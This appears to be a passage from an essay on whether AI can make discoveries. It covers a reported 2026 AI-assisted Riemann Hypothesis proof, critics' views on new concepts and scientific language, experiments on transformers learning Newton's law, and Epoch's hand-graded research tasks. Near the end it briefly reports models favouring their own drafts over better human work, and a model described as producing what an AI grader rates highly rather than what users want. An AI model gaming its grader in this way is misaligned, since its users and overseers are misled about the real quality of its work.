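In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof of the full hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI. Some forecasters expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Levent Alpöge and Claude solved it in November 2026.

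Their proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar but easier problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. If a polynomial in one variable has degree D and is zero m times over at each of N points, then N × m ≤ D, so N must be small if m is large. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero several times over, because the idea comes from calculus. The substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a million lifts for the first trillion numbers.

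Alpöge says he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the search to a setting where they might work for the primes. By his account, Claude then went further than he could follow. A timeline Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

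Long reasoning was essential because no short text could contain this proof. An ordinary written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no referee could read, so the proof also needed an exact checker. Lean confirms only that the argument proves the theorem stated in the file, so the people who certified the proof also had to check that this theorem is Riemann's. Making many attempts mattered more in OpenAI's run, where a failure on one problem wasted only computation. The checking was less complete in that run, since only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project.

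Marcus says that the Riemann proof needed Alpöge. Nobody has tested this by repeating the search without him. An experimenter with access to the same version of Claude could give it the bare problem in some runs and Alpöge's toy problem in others, and compare how far it gets. A later model would be unsuitable because it may have been trained on the proof. But the broader claim that models discover nothing without an expert guiding them is already hard to reconcile with the October run, where most problems came with one prompt.

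Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Critics who still see a gap in originality have therefore shifted their argument to things that are hard to test.

### New concepts and new questions

Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, grants that models can produce huge amounts of new knowledge by combining existing concepts, but suspects that they can't produce radically new concepts. According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly argued in March 2025 that models only fill in the blanks between known facts, and that they should question their training data and ask unexpected questions.

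"Radically new" is as vague as Turing's "really new", but whether mathematicians later use a concept is a fair substitute test. If they adopt a definition that first appeared in a machine's proof, and use it on problems it wasn't made for, that would seriously weaken the claim about concepts. The Riemann proof might contain such a definition. On a first look, Keating thought the proof was completely different from the quasi-Riemann proof, but without a readable version it is too early to tell. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, which may reveal any new concept it contains.

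Wolf's point about questions has held up better, because people chose the problems in both of these successes. To test it, specialists could rank research questions from models and from their colleagues without knowing the source, then count after a few years how many from each group led to results.

### Language made within a community

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, accepts in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026) that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, such as games with fixed rules, clean data and mathematics. The 2026 proofs therefore don't count against his argument. He also counts molecular biology as a closed space, because scientists agree about which things exist and how they relate but lack the resources to explore every combination.

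Collins's claim concerns science where people still disagree about what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that it found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, while Kepler had to decide which observations to trust. On his account, scientists settle these questions within small communities that develop their own language, which newcomers learn through immersion. Language models use text to imitate members of such a community, but they don't take part in its work.

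It isn't clear what Collins would count as immersion. Suppose a laboratory gives a model access to its messages, meetings and instruments for two years. If Collins accepts that as immersion, his claim is about how people use models, and a better harness could overcome the limit. If he doesn't, he needs to name something observable that is missing.

A refutation of Collins's claim would have to come from a field with an ongoing dispute. In the early 1970s, for example, physicists argued about whether Joseph Weber's detectors had picked up gravitational waves, and much of the argument was about what would count as a good detector. If a model joined a dispute like this and proposed a distinction or term that specialists on both sides adopted, Collins's claim would be false. The model wouldn't have to do this alone, since Collins holds that no human scientist does either.

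### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of invention. As the Free Press Journal described it in October 2026, the test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Many of the theory's ingredients were known by 1911. Einstein had argued in 1907 that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory explains.

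If the model succeeded, it would be very hard to argue that language models can only fill gaps between known facts. A failure would be much less informative. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might simply be weak. The tester should at least check that the model can solve the physics exams of the time. Thousands of physicists also had this information in 1911, and nearly all failed to find the theory, so a failure wouldn't distinguish the model from most physicists.

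Later knowledge can also leak into the test. The training data may include a 1911 textbook in a reprint with a modern preface, and a prompt that mentions curved space gives away much of the answer.

Mercury's orbit provides a partial check on a theory of gravity, because a correct theory has to produce the 43 arcseconds. But in 1898 Paul Gerber published a formula that gives the right number from a derivation that physicists later rejected. A model that writes thousands of candidate theories would probably produce some like Gerber's. Requiring a second correct prediction, such as how far the sun bends starlight, would rule out many of them.

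### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried something similar on a much smaller scale. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. They gave it only positions, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

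Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, without knowing why planets move that way. Newton's law explains the ellipses and much else. It gives the force between the sun and a planet as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, Vafa and colleagues retrained it on a small amount of data about forces. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the rest.

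The network was given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, a program searched for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of simulated systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law on all five samples, so the test could be passed.

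A planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit, so positions alone can't reveal that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the first test and by supplying two true values from each new system in the second.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn little more than what they need for prediction. When the researchers retrained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves.

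*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on planets to design choices. The network treats each bin as a separate word, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this so poorly that a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds inside the network, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone 1/r². Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

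They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give the next position as roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a × Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a, while one that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it. With two positions, the researchers could read the force off the network's internal values almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With a hundred, they could read off the shape of the ellipse instead, and the predictions were more accurate.

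So a transformer can represent Newton's force, and Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't show a limit of the architecture. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also looked for the force inside the network and didn't repeat the test of retraining the network on a few examples.

Generalizing from this small network to large language models is an even bigger leap. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* notes that the largest models have roughly 10,000 times as many parameters, yet it offers the result as the answer to Patel's question, saying that models make no discoveries because they don't learn the laws behind the data. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that explanation. The small network had never read a sentence or an equation, and it had no way to propose a law and test it. The result does show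 that near-perfect prediction isn't enough evidence that a model of any size has found the underlying law.

Vafa and colleagues tested three large 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems, but the prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Most predictions were poor, even though the models had surely read about Newton's law. A good test of current models would replace that law with an invented one, such as a force proportional to 1/r^2.5, and let the model write code. Memory wouldn't help, but a model that looks for laws should find the invented one.

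### Research without a checker

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on work that no program can grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the output by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

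On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Anthropic found similar problems when specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, in a biology research exercise. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's report of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

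Relying on a first attempt sounds easy to fix, since a harness can simply demand ten. But someone then has to choose among the ten. Voting is useless for research articles because no two are the same. In the simplest statistical model, the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, and the judge's scores have a correlation ρ with true quality. The draft with the highest score then beats the average draft by

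ρ × m(k)

standard deviations, where m(k) is about 1.5 for the best of ten drafts and 2.5 for the best of a hundred. A perfect judge gains 1.5 from ten drafts and a full point more from the other ninety. A judge with ρ = 0.2 gains 0.3 from ten and only 0.2 more from the other ninety. If ρ is zero, the extra drafts add nothing.

A model's preference for its own work is worse than random error because it doesn't average out. If a model scores all its own drafts too highly, each additional draft is another chance for one to be chosen over a better piece by a person.

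Poor judgement may not be the only problem. Epoch could have a model write ten articles for the same assignment, then have the model and an employee independently choose one. If the employee's choice met the standard and the model's didn't, the model could do the work but couldn't recognise which article was good enough. If none of the ten met the standard, better selection wouldn't be enough.

### Can developers train judgement?

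Defenders of language models reply that research judgement is just another skill that training can improve. People learn it from supervisors' criticism and from failed projects, and developers could collect both kinds of feedback for a model. Parts of research judgement also have right answers. For example, a model could predict which of two experiments will work before anyone runs them.

These answers arrive slowly. A proof checker can mark many attempts in the time a biologist waits for one experiment, and it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Developers can get faster feedback by having another model do the grading, but the model in training may then learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly,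 which might not be what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but it is consistent with the low score Epoch's human graders gave Astra.

Judgement may still be trainable, but a higher score from the grader used in training is weak evidence that it has improved. A developer could train a model to predict the results of biology experiments, then test whether it also gets better at choosing among its own drafts on Epoch's tasks, with people grading. An improvement there would support the view that judgement is a general, trainable skill. If the model improved only in biology, developers would have to collect slow and expensive feedback for each field.
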